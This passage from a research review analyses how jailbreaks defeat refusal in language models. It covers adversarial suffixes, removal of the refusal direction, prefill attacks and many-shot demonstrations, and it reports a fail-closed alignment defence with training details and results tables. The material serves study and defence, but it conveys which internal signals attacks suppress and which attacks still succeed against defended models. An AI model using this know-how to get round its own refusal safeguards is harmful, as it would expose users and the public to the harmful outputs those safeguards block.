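| The context selects a behaviour | Steady | Falls gradually |

The refusal signal alone therefore cannot distinguish selection from a gate that has failed to recognize harm. A researcher would also need to measure harmfulness, as Zhao and colleagues did, and to take the measurements at the same positions in every prompt. Selection predicts that the harm signal will stay steady, but it might not, because a long run of harmful text could also change what the model treats as harmful.

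### Measurements of the two signals

Many attacks weaken the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues added one adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model answer, to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. The suffix made the refusal direction almost as weak as it is on harmless instructions, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it strong. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. Nobody has shown whether a long run of demonstrations has the same effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that the refusal signal falls markedly under adversarial prompts, and its method trains models to refuse while the direction is randomly removed.

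In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that six kinds of attack weakened the refusal direction by up to 83%. In one case, they also tested whether this weakening caused the harmful replies. They used a Gemma 2 9B model with extra refusal training. One attack weakened its refusal direction by 96.4% and drew harmful replies to 82.0% of requests. Restoring the direction while the model wrote cut that rate to zero, but adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%. This is strong evidence that the gate was not merely outweighed, at least for that attack and model.

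The evidence is mixed on whether attacks remove the model's harm signal. Jain and colleagues' attacks made unsafe inputs resemble safe ones, which suggests the model failed to detect the harm, but Zhao and colleagues found attacks that left the signal in place. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for the signal using 40 pairs of prompts that differed in one harmful word, such as "bomb" instead of "cake". They copied hidden states from the harmful prompt into the harmless one. In a small Qwen model, this caused refusal most often when the copied states came from the middle layers just after the harmful word, and the effect was weaker at the end of the prompt. Even when an adversarial suffix suppressed the signal at the end, the earlier signal often remained.

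Some of that persistence is inevitable, since a suffix cannot change the hidden states before it. Demonstrations come before the request, so they can change every hidden state in it. Hu and colleagues' result therefore does not show that the early signal would persist after many demonstrations.

The best evidence from demonstrations themselves comes from Chen and colleagues, who saw hidden states drift from those of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. This drift is consistent with both selection and a fooled gate, because their map did not separate harm from refusal. The behavioural curves do not distinguish the two explanations either. When Ackerman and Panickssery replicated the power law for harmful replies, the average declined smoothly, but an average over many prompts can decline smoothly even if a gate fails suddenly on each one.

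Dai and Patel found that benign examples can make Llama comply less than it does without demonstrations, which favours selection more clearly. A context that selects between a cautious assistant and an unrestricted one could have this effect, but there is no reason to expect it from a gate that responds only to harm in the new request. In Halawi and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels took effect late in the network. If harmful demonstrations also take effect late, earlier layers could represent harm before then.

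Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the refusal direction as the number of demonstrations grows. Such a study could record the harm and refusal signals after zero to 256 harmful demonstrations, and after equally long runs of harmless ones. It could then restore the refusal direction to its usual strength, as Coalson and Hong did. If the model started refusing again, that would show that the weakened signal is a cause of override.

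### Training several refusal directions

Coalson and Hong describe ordinary refusal as fail-open, like a door that unlocks when the power is cut. They confirmed in four models that removing one direction sharply increases harmful replies, regardless of what other refusal directions exist. They propose fail-closed alignment, which trains refusal to keep working when some of its parts are removed.

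Training runs for ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction whose removal disables refusal and remove it together with all the directions from earlier rounds. They then fine-tune the model to refuse without them. The loss is

loss = [−log probability of a refusal, with the directions removed] + λ × [divergence from the original model on harmless requests]

The first term trains the model to refuse in a new way. The second leaves the directions in place and keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. They set λ to 1 and used 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless requests, mostly with replies written by the model itself.

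The table shows the average rate of harmful replies under the six attacks, and the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-looking requests that each model answered:

| Model | Harmful replies, before | After | Harmless requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
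| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Refusal became much more robust, though Llama 2 and the larger Gemma also refused many more harmless requests. The overall rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for the best of four rival defences, but the difference could be due to chance.

Coalson and Hong found that the attacks weakened the first five of the new directions in Llama 3 8B by 10–58%. One attack reduced all five by only 10–15%, while two others reduced the first two by more than half and the remaining three by 25–45%. The model still refused, giving harmful replies to at most 1.5% of requests under any attack. By these figures, the attacks weakened all five directions but eliminated none, which is a more accurate description than Coalson and Hong's statement that no attack suppresses all the directions at once.

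Removing all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful replies from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round, doing the same raised it to 97%. Cumulative removal therefore seems to produce redundancy. But since the model still refuses without any of the ten directions, some of its refusal must depend on something else. The last five directions hardly appeared on any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model nonlinear ways of refusing that their search cannot detect. The training also did not fully eliminate single points of weakness. A fresh search of the trained Llama 3 8B found a direction whose removal led to harmful replies to 17% of requests, compared with 93% before training.

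The defence also did not make safety deep in every model. When the reply was prefilled with the opening tokens of an agreeing answer, the trained Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 83.5–87.5% of requests, although it had done best against the six attacks. Three of the other models gave harmful replies to at most 5.5%.

The tests covered the six attacks, disguised text, and thousands of random variations of the same request. None used many demonstrations, such as a long context in which an assistant repeatedly complies.

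The omission matters because redundancy helps most when its parts fail separately. Suppose a model has five refusal directions, any one of which is enough to make it refuse, and each fails on half of all prompts. If the failures are independent, all five fail together on about 3% of prompts. If the failures always coincide, the model fails to refuse on 50%. Directions that respond to different features of a request might be hard to disable together. But if the context selects the behaviour, evidence that the assistant answers everything could weaken all five at once, and they might protect the model little better than one would.
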